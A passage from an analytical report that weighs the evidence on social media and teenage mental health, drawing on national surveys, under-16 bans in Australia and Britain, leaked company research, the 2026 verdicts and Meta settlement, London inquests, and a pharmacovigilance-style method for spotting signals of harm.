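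Hospital admissions also rose. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues report that admissions of adolescents for suicidal thoughts or attempts doubled in the United States between 2008 and 2015. In Britain, admissions for self-harm among 11- to 17-year-olds rose by 60% among girls and 42% among boys between 2005 and 2019, mostly after 2010.

National statistics are a poor early warning of a product's harms. They shift only after millions of people have used it, and they don't show which of many changes was responsible. In 2014 the rise was a good reason to look for causes, and social media was an obvious candidate. The college surveys could have given a more specific warning five years earlier.

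### Other explanations for the rise

Doctors may have found more depression because they looked for it. In 2009 an American expert panel recommended screening 12- to 18-year-olds for depression where treatment was available. Screening would increase diagnoses even if teenagers felt no different. It explains less of the rise in SAMHSA's survey, in which teenagers report their own symptoms whether or not they have seen a doctor.

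Hospital coding is a more serious problem for the figures on self-harm. A doctor who treats a girl for an overdose has to decide whether to record it as deliberate. American hospitals also switched to a new set of diagnostic codes in October 2015. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues argue that greater awareness is unlikely to explain the trend because life-threatening cases rose too. But if doctors become more willing to record overdoses as deliberate, recorded self-harm will rise even if the number of overdoses does not. Deaths are better evidence, and Fernández Kranz reports that suicide among Spanish girls aged 15 to 19 began to rise relative to boys after 2010. However, these deaths are so rare that the figures can swing from year to year.

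The recession that began in late 2007 does not fit the American timing well, because teenage depression rose most while the economy was recovering. The growth in parental overdose deaths, which Odgers emphasizes, fits better but would not explain much of what happened in Spain. Teenagers may also have become more willing to admit they are sad, or quicker to treat ordinary sadness as illness. This cultural explanation is the hardest to test, since it predicts rising figures in almost every survey, but it would not explain a real increase in suicide. Social media may also have changed how teenagers talk about their moods, in which case the cultural and social media explanations overlap.

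Braghieri and colleagues roughly estimate that Facebook accounts for 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The proportion who had been severely depressed in the past year rose by about 12 percentage points over that period, and Facebook's arrival raised it by about 3. They warn that this estimate relies on strong assumptions, including that Facebook's effects stayed the same for 15 years.

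The timing does not fit this estimate well. Facebook opened to the public in 2006, but depression among 12- to 17-year-olds did not start rising until about 2012. If Facebook had affected them as quickly as it seems to have affected college students, some of the increase should have come earlier. Haidt and Rausch emphasize constant access to social media on smartphones, which fits the later date better. But on that view, a study of Facebook on college computers in 2005 is weaker evidence about the national trend. Haidt and Rausch accept that their evidence does not prove that social media were a major cause of the rise, but argue that it makes this much more plausible.

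### National bans as experiments

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. If the rule worked, researchers could see what happens when nearly all of a teenager's friends leave at once. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and a parent of each for over two years. It surveyed them just before the rule began and again in March and April 2026, and published the first results in *Early days, early insights*.

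| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the rule | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Used a restricted platform at all | 86% | 81% |
| Used social media daily | 61% | 58% |

Around half of the children who kept accounts said the platform had not checked their age. Few used a VPN or someone else's identity document, so most had not needed to get around an age check. Some platforms can also be used without an account. Children used messaging apps and played online games more often than before, but spent about as much time on sport and with friends. The share of young users whose parents did not know they used social media rose from about a quarter to a third.

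These results can't show whether leaving social media improves mental health, because so few children left. Suppose giving up daily use protected one child in ten from depression, which would be a very large effect. Daily use fell by three percentage points, so depression among all the children would fall by only 0.3 points. In a survey of 4,000 children, chance alone could easily move the figure by nearly a point.

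The evaluation will have a second problem even if the platforms start checking ages properly. The rule began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so there is no comparison group of Australian children of the same age. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but these teenagers are often friends, and a 16-year-old may use Instagram less because her younger friends have gone. The first survey also took place at the end of the school year and the second during term, which could affect children's moods.

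The British government announced a social media ban for under-16s in June 2026 and put the regulations before Parliament on December 8, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). From May 26, 2027, platforms will have to use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s out. The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and at least seven other services, but not messaging apps. The communications regulator, Ofcom, will publish the list in May.

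The British ban will therefore start more than 17 months after the Australian one, and other countries plan limits of their own. Researchers could compare these countries as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges, using children in countries where a ban has not yet started as the comparison group. They would need to ask children in each country the same questions about mood before its ban begins, and British researchers have less than six months left to do so.

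## What the companies' own research showed

Facebook had a record of what each user saw and did, and it could compare people with and without a feature at any time. Outside economists had to work out even its launch dates from archived web pages. Facebook and its rivals did study how their products affected people, but outsiders often learned the results years later, from leaks and lawsuits.

| What the company had | When | When outsiders learned of it | What outsiders saw |
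|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's experiment on emotional posts | January 2012 | June 2014 | A journal article |
| Facebook's review of research on well-being | December 2017 | December 2017 | The company's own post |
| Instagram's test of hiding like counts | 2019 | September 2021 | Leaked slides |
| Instagram's body-image survey | 2019 | September 2021 | Leaked slides |
| Email on plastic-surgery filters | October 2019 | November 2023 | Quotations in state lawsuits, later the email in court |
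| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Quotations in a plaintiffs' filing |
| Béjar's survey of Instagram users | 2021 | November 2023 | Results that Béjar made public |
| Snap's count of sextortion reports | November 2022 | October 2024 | Quotations in New Mexico's lawsuit |
| Instagram's comparison of teenagers with adults | 2023 | August 2026 | A staff chat shown to a jury |

Leaked slides and emails read out in court show what employees wrote. Quotations in a complaint deserve less trust, because the lawyer drafting it can pick the most damaging sentence out of thousands of pages and leave out the sample size. Project Mercury and most of what outsiders know about TikTok and Snap became public through quotations in complaints.

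### What Facebook published before 2018

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It hid some of the cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy ones from another. Adam Kramer, the Facebook data scientist who led the experiment, later said he had wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. The results suggested the opposite, since people who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote slightly fewer cheerful words. But the effect was at most 0.02 standard deviations, and Kramer's team counted words instead of asking people how they felt, so the study could have missed people who felt left out and posted nothing.

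The team published the study in June 2014, and the lack of consent caused an outcry. The experiment is better evidence of what Facebook could do than of how it affected users' moods. It involved more than 50 times as many people as a trial needs to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and a short questionnaire would have made the results far more useful.

In December 2017, a month after Twenge's paper on the American surveys appeared online, Facebook published a post on whether time on social media is bad for people. David Ginsberg, its research director, and Moira Burke, a research scientist, wrote that it depends on how people use it, and conceded that people who mostly scroll and read tend to feel worse afterwards. In one experiment they cited, students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood by the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. Burke's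 work with Robert Kraut, who had led the Pittsburgh studies, linked exchanging more messages and comments to less loneliness and depression.

Facebook had an interest in this answer, which amounts to advice to interact more on Facebook. Anyone could check the studies behind it, but few concerned teenagers and many showed only correlations. When Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed the research in 2022, most studies did not show the expected difference between active and passive use. Still, by the end of 2017 Facebook had publicly accepted that scrolling was associated with low mood, which was reason enough to test for the effect in its youngest users.

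### Likes, body image and filters

In 2019 Instagram ran a trial called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Facebook could have run a similar trial when it introduced the like button ten years earlier. According to the leaked slides, Instagram's staff saw no change in overall well-being. The company said that some people liked the change and others found it annoying, and in May 2021 it made hiding the counts optional. Users in the test could still see their own totals, so those who got few likes still knew it. Even so, the result is evidence against a large effect from a feature that critics often blame.

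A much more famous slide from 2019 summarized a survey in six countries. It became public in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. According to Haidt and Rausch, one in three teenage girls said Instagram had made them feel worse about their bodies, while 22% said it had helped.

As Facebook pointed out that month, the figure covers only girls who had said they were struggling with how they felt about their bodies. If half of all girls were struggling, about one in six girls overall would have blamed Instagram. Facebook added that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

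Both corrections are fair, but social comparison theory had predicted that girls who already disliked their bodies would be most at risk. Among these girls, those who thought Instagram made the problem worse outnumbered those who thought it helped. In another internal survey, of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of users overall.

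Instagram's researchers also reported that teenagers, unprompted, blamed the app for rising anxiety and depression. Facebook replied that some of its research involved only 40 teenagers and did not measure cause and effect. All these surveys share the second weakness, because a girl cannot know how she would have felt without Instagram, though Facebook was in a much better position to find out.

The dispute over filters shows how executives treated a warning that fell short of proof. Some Instagram filters reshaped a user's nose or jaw in ways that make-up could not. In October 2019 Margaret Stewart, a senior employee, asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and others to support a ban on these filters. She wrote that the technology was too new for much research, but that the outside experts the company had consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". The Tech Oversight Project's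 *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026) quotes her email from a court transcript. The publisher is a campaign group hostile to the company, so its commentary should be read with more caution than the transcript.

Instagram banned the filters temporarily. An executive then objected that a blanket ban would make the company less competitive in Asian markets. A memo gave its leaders a choice between keeping the ban, which would limit growth, and allowing the filters without recommending them, which left a "notable well-being risk". Mosseri and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, chose to allow them. According to the states' 2023 complaint, Zuckerberg had said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they did harm. Stewart told him that hard data proving harm might not exist "for many years, if ever", and that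 she had hoped for some protection in the meantime.

The quoted emails do not show how many experts the company consulted or what it asked them, and expert opinions are not measurements. But Stewart was describing a warning signal, while Zuckerberg was asking for proof. Instagram could have obtained better data within months by withholding the filters from a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their body image with everyone else's. The survey and the email gave the company enough warning by the end of 2019 to justify such a test. Parents and outside researchers did not see the survey until 2021 or the email until 2023.

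### Project Mercury

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began planning a study called Project Mercury in 2019. It worked with the market research firm Nielsen and asked selected users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and negative social comparison, according to TechSpot's account of a filing by American school districts that are suing the company. Meta did not publish the result or continue the research.

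The plaintiffs say that Meta buried the study because it disliked the results. They quote one researcher who argued internally that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and they report that staff compared the company's conduct to the tobacco industry's. Meta's official objection internally was that bad press about social media had biased the participants. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs quote Meta's documents out of context.

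The claim about the press is plausible but incomplete. If Nielsen assigned people at random, those who quit and those who stayed had read the same news on average. Bad press could then have made the first group happier only if people who quit felt better, or said they did, because they expected to. Every deactivation study has this problem, including the trials that Meta helped run later in 2020. Meta could have tested its objection by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved, but it ended the project without doing so.

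The plaintiffs' quotations also don't show that Project Mercury found a large effect. TechSpot doesn't give the sample size or the effect size. How adults felt after a week without Facebook would also reveal little about how Instagram affects a 13-year-old. The plaintiffs complain that Meta kept the result from Congress while saying it had no definitive evidence of harm to teenagers. One study of Facebook users would not have been definitive, but if Meta had disclosed it, members of Congress could have asked why nobody had repeated it with teenagers.

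### Béjar's survey and the missing question about feelings

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, led a survey of Instagram users about their experiences in the past week. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, 13% had seen violent or disturbing images and 28% had witnessed bullying. Haidt and Rausch put the sample at more than 200,000 users of all ages, while the Tech Oversight Project puts it at about 269,000. Béjar made the results public in November 2023.

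These answers are better evidence than the body-image survey, because a girl knows whether a stranger propositioned her even if she cannot say how Instagram affected her mood. Users who had a bad experience may have been more willing to respond, and teenagers may differ over what counts as an advance. But even if the true figure were half as high, about one young user in 15 would have received an unwanted advance in a week.

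Meta's published statistics had made bullying seem much rarer. In November 2021 it estimated that bullying and harassment made up 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram. At the lower rate, a teenager who sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, has about a 30% chance of seeing at least one such post in a week (1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰), which is close to Béjar's 28%. The agreement is partly luck, because bullying is not spread evenly and Meta's definition may have been narrower than a teenager's. But the calculation shows that both figures could be accurate, and that the one Meta chose to publish was much less useful to a parent. Meta said that surveys like Béjar's had led it to add features such as warnings about hurtful comments.

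The survey also asked how bad each experience had made people feel, which could have linked direct harms to mood. In messages read in court in February 2026, a researcher wrote of being told to delete those answers "for policy/legal reasons" and no longer being allowed to ask about emotions. Mosseri testified that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had data from the survey. The messages are evidence that someone did not want the question analyzed. The Tech Oversight Project treats them as proof that Meta knew it was harming teenagers, but they don't show what the answers were.

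Meta also did not publish Project MYST, a study with the University of Chicago that Mosseri had approved but said he did not remember. It found no association between parents' supervision and how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. Teenagers who had experienced more hardship, such as bullying or a close relationship with an alcoholic, were less attentive. The campaign group concludes that supervision makes no difference, but parents may supervise most closely when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit.

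### TikTok and Snap

TikTok's internal research mostly concerns lost time. In a 2024 court filing that Haidt and Rausch quote, Nebraska's attorney general described studies in which users blamed heavy use for lost sleep, missed deadlines and poor schoolwork. Every participant in one study found time on TikTok harder to manage than time on other social media. That wording suggests a small set of interviews, which can identify a problem but can't show how common it is.

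In October 2024, faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok revealed that the company had tested a tool that prompts teenagers after an hour of use. Their average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok had promoted the tool as a protection for teenagers. The company replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context. The result is not evidence about mental health, but it is strong evidence that the prompt hardly reduced use.

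Employees at Snap, which owns Snapchat, acknowledged in internal emails that Snapstreaks encouraged compulsive use, according to TechSpot's account of the school districts' filing. A streak counts how many days in a row two friends have sent each other snaps, and it disappears if either misses a day. New Mexico's lawsuit against Snap quoted employees discussing roughly 10,000 sextortion reports a month in November 2022. Snap says the state misrepresented its internal documents. We can't tell from the reports how many users were victims, since many victims never report and some reports may be mistaken, but 10,000 a month is more than enough to justify investigating direct harm.

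### What lawyers took out of the slides

By 2023 Instagram's staff had found that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. Company lawyers removed these figures from slides for Mosseri, MLex (2026) reported from a trial in Oakland, California. On August 25, 2026, the jury saw a chat in which staff discussed the changes. One employee guessed that the lawyers wanted no paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Another said the aim was to avoid "more facebook files", meaning another leak like Haugen's.

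Mosseri told the court that he had not known about this and had never asked for less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who took part in the chat, said his team had moved some of the removed material to later slides. He also said the meeting had led to Teen Accounts, the more restricted accounts that Instagram introduced in 2024. If so, the edits did not stop the executives from acting, but they did keep the numbers from anyone who might later obtain the slides.

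The 2.5-fold difference is hard to interpret without a base rate, since 2.5 times a very small number may still be small. Teenagers may also look for such material more often than adults do. But Instagram's software selects much of what they see, and the difference could matter a great deal for a girl with anorexia. Another document from 2023 showed that only 33% of teenagers knew about Instagram's "Take a Break" tool, and attributed the low awareness to a deliberate limit on how often the app promoted such tools.

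### The verdicts and the settlement

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. The jurors found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), or $5,000 for each violation. In August a judge in the same case ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, finding that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations had contributed to depression, self-harm and other problems among the state's young people. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Meta said it would appeal. In October, Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported an order for $25 billion, but it concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook.

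On March 25, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Half the money was compensation and half was punitive damages, with Meta liable for 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, for the rest, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and Google appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

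The day after the jury saw the chat, Meta settled with attorneys general from nearly every state, ending the Oakland trial. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states put the total at up to $17 billion and Meta at about $18 billion. The difference seems to come from a separate agreement with Texas, which AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) includes in its total. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion only if its rivals adopt similar limits and make matching payments. The full $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

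Under the terms Meta (2026) announced, users under 18 get a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta will hide like counts from them by default, mute most notifications during school hours and let them choose a feed without personalized recommendations. It will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) also lists muted notifications from 10pm to 7am and a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s, which Stewart had wanted for everyone in 2019.

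By 2011, psychologists could have suggested hiding like counts and muting notifications at night, but Project Daisy is a reason to doubt that hiding like counts would help much. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement, and lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, though the public may never see the auditor's reports.

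No second Los Angeles jury has tested the first jury's conclusion. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the next case during jury selection, and Snap did the same a few days later.

### What a verdict establishes about cause

The New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people. A company can mislead people whether its product harms one child in a hundred or one in ten, so the $375 million verdict doesn't measure how much depression Instagram causes. The judge's later ruling did address causes, but it was one judge's reading of the evidence at one trial. Settlements don't include any findings.

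In Los Angeles, jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, a lower bar than finding that it created them. She testified that she constantly compared herself with others and ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. Meta and Google pointed to medical records that suggested abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. Jurors could accept this evidence and still conclude that Instagram and YouTube had made her worse. The verdict concerned one woman whose use was extreme, so it cannot show what the apps do to an average teenager.

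A product can also harm many people without any of them being able to prove it from statistics. In the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, 28 of the 200 heavy users were depressed. At the rate for everyone else, 18 would have been. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it caused 10 of the 28 cases, or about 36%. Any one of the 28 who sued with only these figures would lose, because she would probably have been depressed anyway. Statistics alone can show that heavy use probably caused a plaintiff's depression only if it more than doubles the risk. Otherwise she needs evidence about herself, such as a diary showing that her mood improves each time she gives up the app and worsens when she goes back.

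## Case reports, complaints and what users said

A diary like that can't show how common a problem is, and neither can a doctor's account of one patient or a child's call to a helpline. But such reports often arrive years before survey or trial results, and they can describe harms that researchers haven't thought to ask about. They are most reliable for direct harms such as sextortion, where the victim could see what happened.

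### Two London inquests

Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14. She had seemed to be flourishing at school but had become depressed. Her father, Ian Russell, had her phone, but the social media companies took years to give the coroner's court their data on her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

The inquest ended on September 30, 2022, with the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluding that Molly died by self-harm while suffering from "depression and the negative effects of on-line content". Two weeks later, in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he wrote that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to binges of images, videos and text, some of which she had not asked for. Some of the material romanticized self-harm, and some discouraged talking to people who might have helped. He thought this material had probably worsened her mental health and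 contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

That is a low bar, and the coroner did not find that Molly would have lived without this material. Her depression may have led her to look for some of it. But he had much better evidence than most case reports contain, because he could see what the platforms had shown her. Companies had avoided disclosing such data in some earlier inquests, according to the campaign group Clean Up the Internet. The companies' witnesses disagreed even after seeing the posts. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that the family said some posts encouraged suicide but a Meta executive thought they were safe, while Pinterest's witness admitted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it.

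A coroner had warned about a similar case nearly four years before Molly died. Tallulah Wilson died in October 2012, aged 15, after posting about self-harm and suicide on the blogging site Tumblr, where thousands of people read her posts. Hassell (2014), in *Regulation 28*, reported that none of the professionals who gave evidence felt they had understood young people's online lives well enough while treating Tallulah. The coroner asked for research and better training.

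Tallulah's case also suggests that simple remedies, such as removing an account, can carry risks. Her mother discovered the posts, and the account was gone by the time Tallulah died. Her psychiatrist later thought that Tallulah might have felt as if she herself had been deleted. Both the posts and the loss of their audience may have harmed her.

Hassell sent her report to the health secretary, with copies to doctors, officials and an internet safety council, but not to any social media company. Tumblr promised to tackle self-harm content anyway, according to HuffPost UK's *Tallulah Wilson Suicide Inquest*. Walker did send his to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter, which had 56 days to say what they would do. He also asked the government to consider age checks, separate platforms for children and an independent regulator.

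Two inquests can't show how often this happens. In *Online harms?*, Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023) examined official records, mostly from inquests, for 544 of the 595 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK from 2014 to 2016. Of these young people, 24% had looked up suicide online, posted suicidal thoughts or been bullied online. Only 5% had been bullied online, and more than half of those had also been bullied in person.

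The 24% is probably too low, because in most of the other cases nobody had recorded anything about the internet. But the researchers had no comparison group of living teenagers, and someone who is already suicidal may well go online because of it. They called the causal role unclear.

People who have seen such material can at least describe their immediate reaction. In the Australian survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, about half the respondents had seen it, often by accident. Most said it had worsened their mood, and a minority said it had led them to harm themselves again.

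### What helplines, doctors and teachers noticed

ChildLine, a British helpline for children, had some of the earliest useful numbers. It dealt with 2,410 cases of cyberbullying in 2011–12 and 4,507 in 2012–13, a rise of 87%, according to the BBC's *Cyberbullying 'on rise'*. Family Law's *Childline report reveals an increase in self harm bullying and suicide* (2014) reported that children mentioned self-harm in almost 47,000 sessions in 2012–13, up 41% in a year. ChildLine (2013) also analyzed more than 10,600 sessions about problems children had faced online.

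Some of the increase may have come from a change in how children contacted the charity. In 2012–13, for the first time, more counseling took place online than by telephone. Children who type to a counselor may spend more time online than those who call, or may find it easier to mention self-harm.

Helpline figures are better for spotting new kinds of problem than for measuring known ones, especially over longer periods. The NSPCC's *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse rise by 36%* reports about 4,300 sessions on online harms in the year to March 2026, less than half the 2012–13 figure. The charity may now count different things or answer fewer children, so the drop is not good evidence that the internet has become twice as safe.

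Doctors and journalists were describing individual cases by 2011. *Online Social Networking and Addiction*, a review from that year, opens with a mother who was too absorbed in Facebook to help her daughter with homework, and mentions similar stories in newspapers. O'Keeffe was making her undocumented observations about depressed patients at about the same time. Nobody had collected these early accounts in a form that others could check.

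The larger surveys of professionals came much later. Haidt and Rausch cite a Meta study of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, 78% of whom said social media worsened depressive disorders in their patients. In a 2024 survey of 2,889 American educators, 84% said social media contributed to students' mental health problems, though 92% blamed a lack of parental involvement.

Clinicians see patients up close, but they mostly see teenagers who became ill and seldom those who use Instagram happily. By 2024, they and teachers had also been reading about the dangers for years. *The representation of adolescent social media use* found that 36% of 302 British newspaper articles on the subject highlighted harmful content. What clinicians and teachers thought in 2024 therefore partly reflects other people's warnings, and notes they made in 2011 would have been more valuable.

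### Asking young people whether they feel harmed

The Pew Research Center surveyed American 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents in autumn 2024. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) reports that 25% of girls and 14% of boys said social media hurt their mental health. Half of girls and 40% of boys said it hurt their sleep. About one teenager in ten said it helped their mental health, but 74% said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people to support them in hard times.

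Haidt and Rausch argue that these benefits are irrelevant to product safety, since many teenagers would also name benefits of alcohol. They are right that one group's enjoyment doesn't make a product safe for another, but the benefits still matter when governments decide whether to ban it.

Parents were more worried. Haidt and Rausch say 44% of parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. Pew asked only parents who were at least somewhat concerned about the subject, so the share of all parents was about 39%.

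Teenagers can overestimate or underestimate the harm social media does. In Pew's survey, 48% said it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on themselves, and 28% said the effect on themselves was mostly positive. Perhaps they overestimate the harm to others because they have heard so much about it. A girl may also blame Instagram for a low mood that comes from trouble at home.

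But teenagers may also underestimate the harm to themselves. A message from a friend feels good immediately, while depression can develop too slowly for anyone to connect it with an app. Among boys and girls combined, 45% said social media hurt their sleep but only 19% said it hurt their mental health. Lost sleep tends to worsen mood, so some of those who reported harm only to their sleep may be affected in ways they haven't noticed. Their answers about sleep deserve more trust, because teenagers know whether they were on their phones at 1am.

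Users can wish that a platform did not exist without reporting that it hurt them. Haidt and The Harris Poll surveyed 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27, according to Fortune's *Nearly half of Gen Zers wish social media never invented* (2024). Half wished that X did not exist, and 47% wished the same of TikTok. The figure was 34% for Instagram, compared with 15% for YouTube and 17% for Netflix, so this was more than a general dislike of screens. Yet in the same poll, 52% said social media had benefited them and 29% said it had hurt them. At least 18% must therefore have wished that TikTok did not exist even though they did not say social media had hurt them.

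In Bursztyn's study of college students, 57% preferred a world without TikTok, but some of them may not have used it, and only a third of its active users agreed. More than half of active Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram, which is harder to dismiss. This regret is good evidence that many people feel stuck with these products, but weaker evidence that the products made them ill.

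### How drug regulators turn reports into a signal

Drug regulators have long used scattered reports to look for possible harms. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report illnesses that followed the use of a drug, and regulators look for combinations of drug and illness that turn up more often than expected. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2005 guidance, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, says that even one well-documented case can be a signal, especially if the illness is extremely rare without the drug or comes back when the patient takes the drug again.

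When there are thousands of reports, regulators can calculate a proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the illness, and b is the number that link the drug to anything else. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. The PRR is the illness's share of reports about this drug divided by its share of reports about other drugs.

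Nobody ran such a system for social media, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a public office has received 10,000 reports of harm to children on apps, 400 of them about one messaging app.

| Invented example | Sextortion | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messaging app | 60 (a) | 340 (b) | 400 |
| All other apps | 240 (c) | 9,360 (d) | 9,600 |

Sextortion makes up 15% of the reports about the messaging app and 2.5% of the reports about other apps, so the PRR is 6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives common thresholds of a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 200, so the office should investigate.

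A PRR of 6 doesn't show that children on this app are six times as likely to suffer sextortion, because the office doesn't know how many children use each app or how many victims never report it. The PRR may be high only because the app attracts few complaints about anything else. News stories and lawsuits can also prompt a rush of reports. If one huge app produces most of the sextortion reports, it raises the average for "all other apps" and can hide the same problem on a smaller app.

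### Why this works for sextortion but not for depression

Sextortion suits this method because the victim knows what happened and which app the blackmailer used. A death linked to an online challenge might suit it even better. If that kind of death is otherwise very rare, two or three reports involving the same challenge would be enough to start an investigation.

Depression caused by social media is much harder to detect from case reports, because depression is also common without social media. In the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, 28 heavy users were depressed, and heavy use caused at most 10 of those cases. Doctors could not tell which ones, so they might report all 28 or none.

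The comparison between apps would fail too. If depression made up a quarter of the reports about every app, the PRR would be 1 for all of them. The office would see the same result whether no app caused depression or all of them caused it equally.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold from 1999 to 2004, caused a similar difficulty because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common among the older people who took it. The reports were still of some use. According to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical*, heart attacks made up a large share of the reports about rofecoxib from the start, though lawyers later filed a growing number of them.

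Medical records would have given clearer evidence. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) compared British patients' rofecoxib prescriptions just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier prescriptions. They found that this method could have revealed the danger within two years of the drug's launch.

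Someone could try the same with depression, but doctors' records don't include hours on Instagram, so the companies would have to supply that data. The result would also be harder to interpret, because depression might itself lead people to spend more time on Instagram.

### What a reporting system could have caught, and when

The statistical methods were in use before Instagram launched, so a government could have set up a reporting system for social media by 2010. It would probably have picked up self-harm content in 2012, when Tallulah Wilson's mother found her daughter's posts. That was five years before Molly Russell died, and one report about Tumblr would have been reason enough to check whether other platforms had the same problem.

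Cyberbullying would have stood out by 2013 at the latest. ChildLine already had thousands of cases, and it could have compared the platforms if its counselors had noted which one each child named.

The date for sextortion is less certain, but it would have been no later than 2022, when Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports of it a month. An employee thought these were probably a small fraction of the abuse. If one in a hundred of the users who complained to Snap had also told a public office, that office would have received about 100 reports a month about a single app.

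Lost sleep is too ordinary for most people to report, but a survey could have asked about it in 2010. A reporting system would probably never have given a reliable warning about depression. Any surge in such reports would most likely have come after the press covered Facebook's leaked slides in 2021, when nobody could have told how many were due to Instagram and how many to the news.

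## When was there enough evidence to act?

Each kind of evidence could have prompted alarm at a different date, and someone often had it years before it became public. The table lists the main signals, including some reassuring ones, in the order they became public. "Available" is the earliest year someone had the evidence or could have gathered it with the methods of the time.

| Signal | Who could see it | Available | Public |
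|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh families became lonelier with more internet use | The researchers | 1997 | 1998 |
| Most of that effect had gone (reassuring) | The researchers | 1998 | 2001 |
| Pictures of thin models made women feel worse about their bodies | Anyone who read the journals | 2002 | 2002 |
| Dutch teenagers who messaged more saw more of their friends (reassuring) | The researchers | 2005 | 2007 |
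| Pediatricians warned of "Facebook depression" | Doctors | 2011 | 2011 |
| Thousands read a 15-year-old's self-harm posts on Tumblr | Tumblr and her readers | 2012 | 2014 |
| Cyberbullying cases at ChildLine nearly doubled | ChildLine | 2013 | 2014 |
| American teenage depression rose two years running | SAMHSA | 2014 | 2014 |
| People who left Facebook for a week felt happier | Any university that ran a trial | 2010 | 2016 |
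| Girls who used social media more had slightly more depressive symptoms | Anyone with the American survey data | 2010 | 2017 |
| Facebook accepted that scrolling goes with low mood | Facebook | 2017 | 2017 |
| The average link with well-being was very small (reassuring) | Anyone with the survey data | 2019 | 2019 |
| Heavy users were about twice as likely to be depressed | Anyone who asked about hours of use | 2012 | 2019 |
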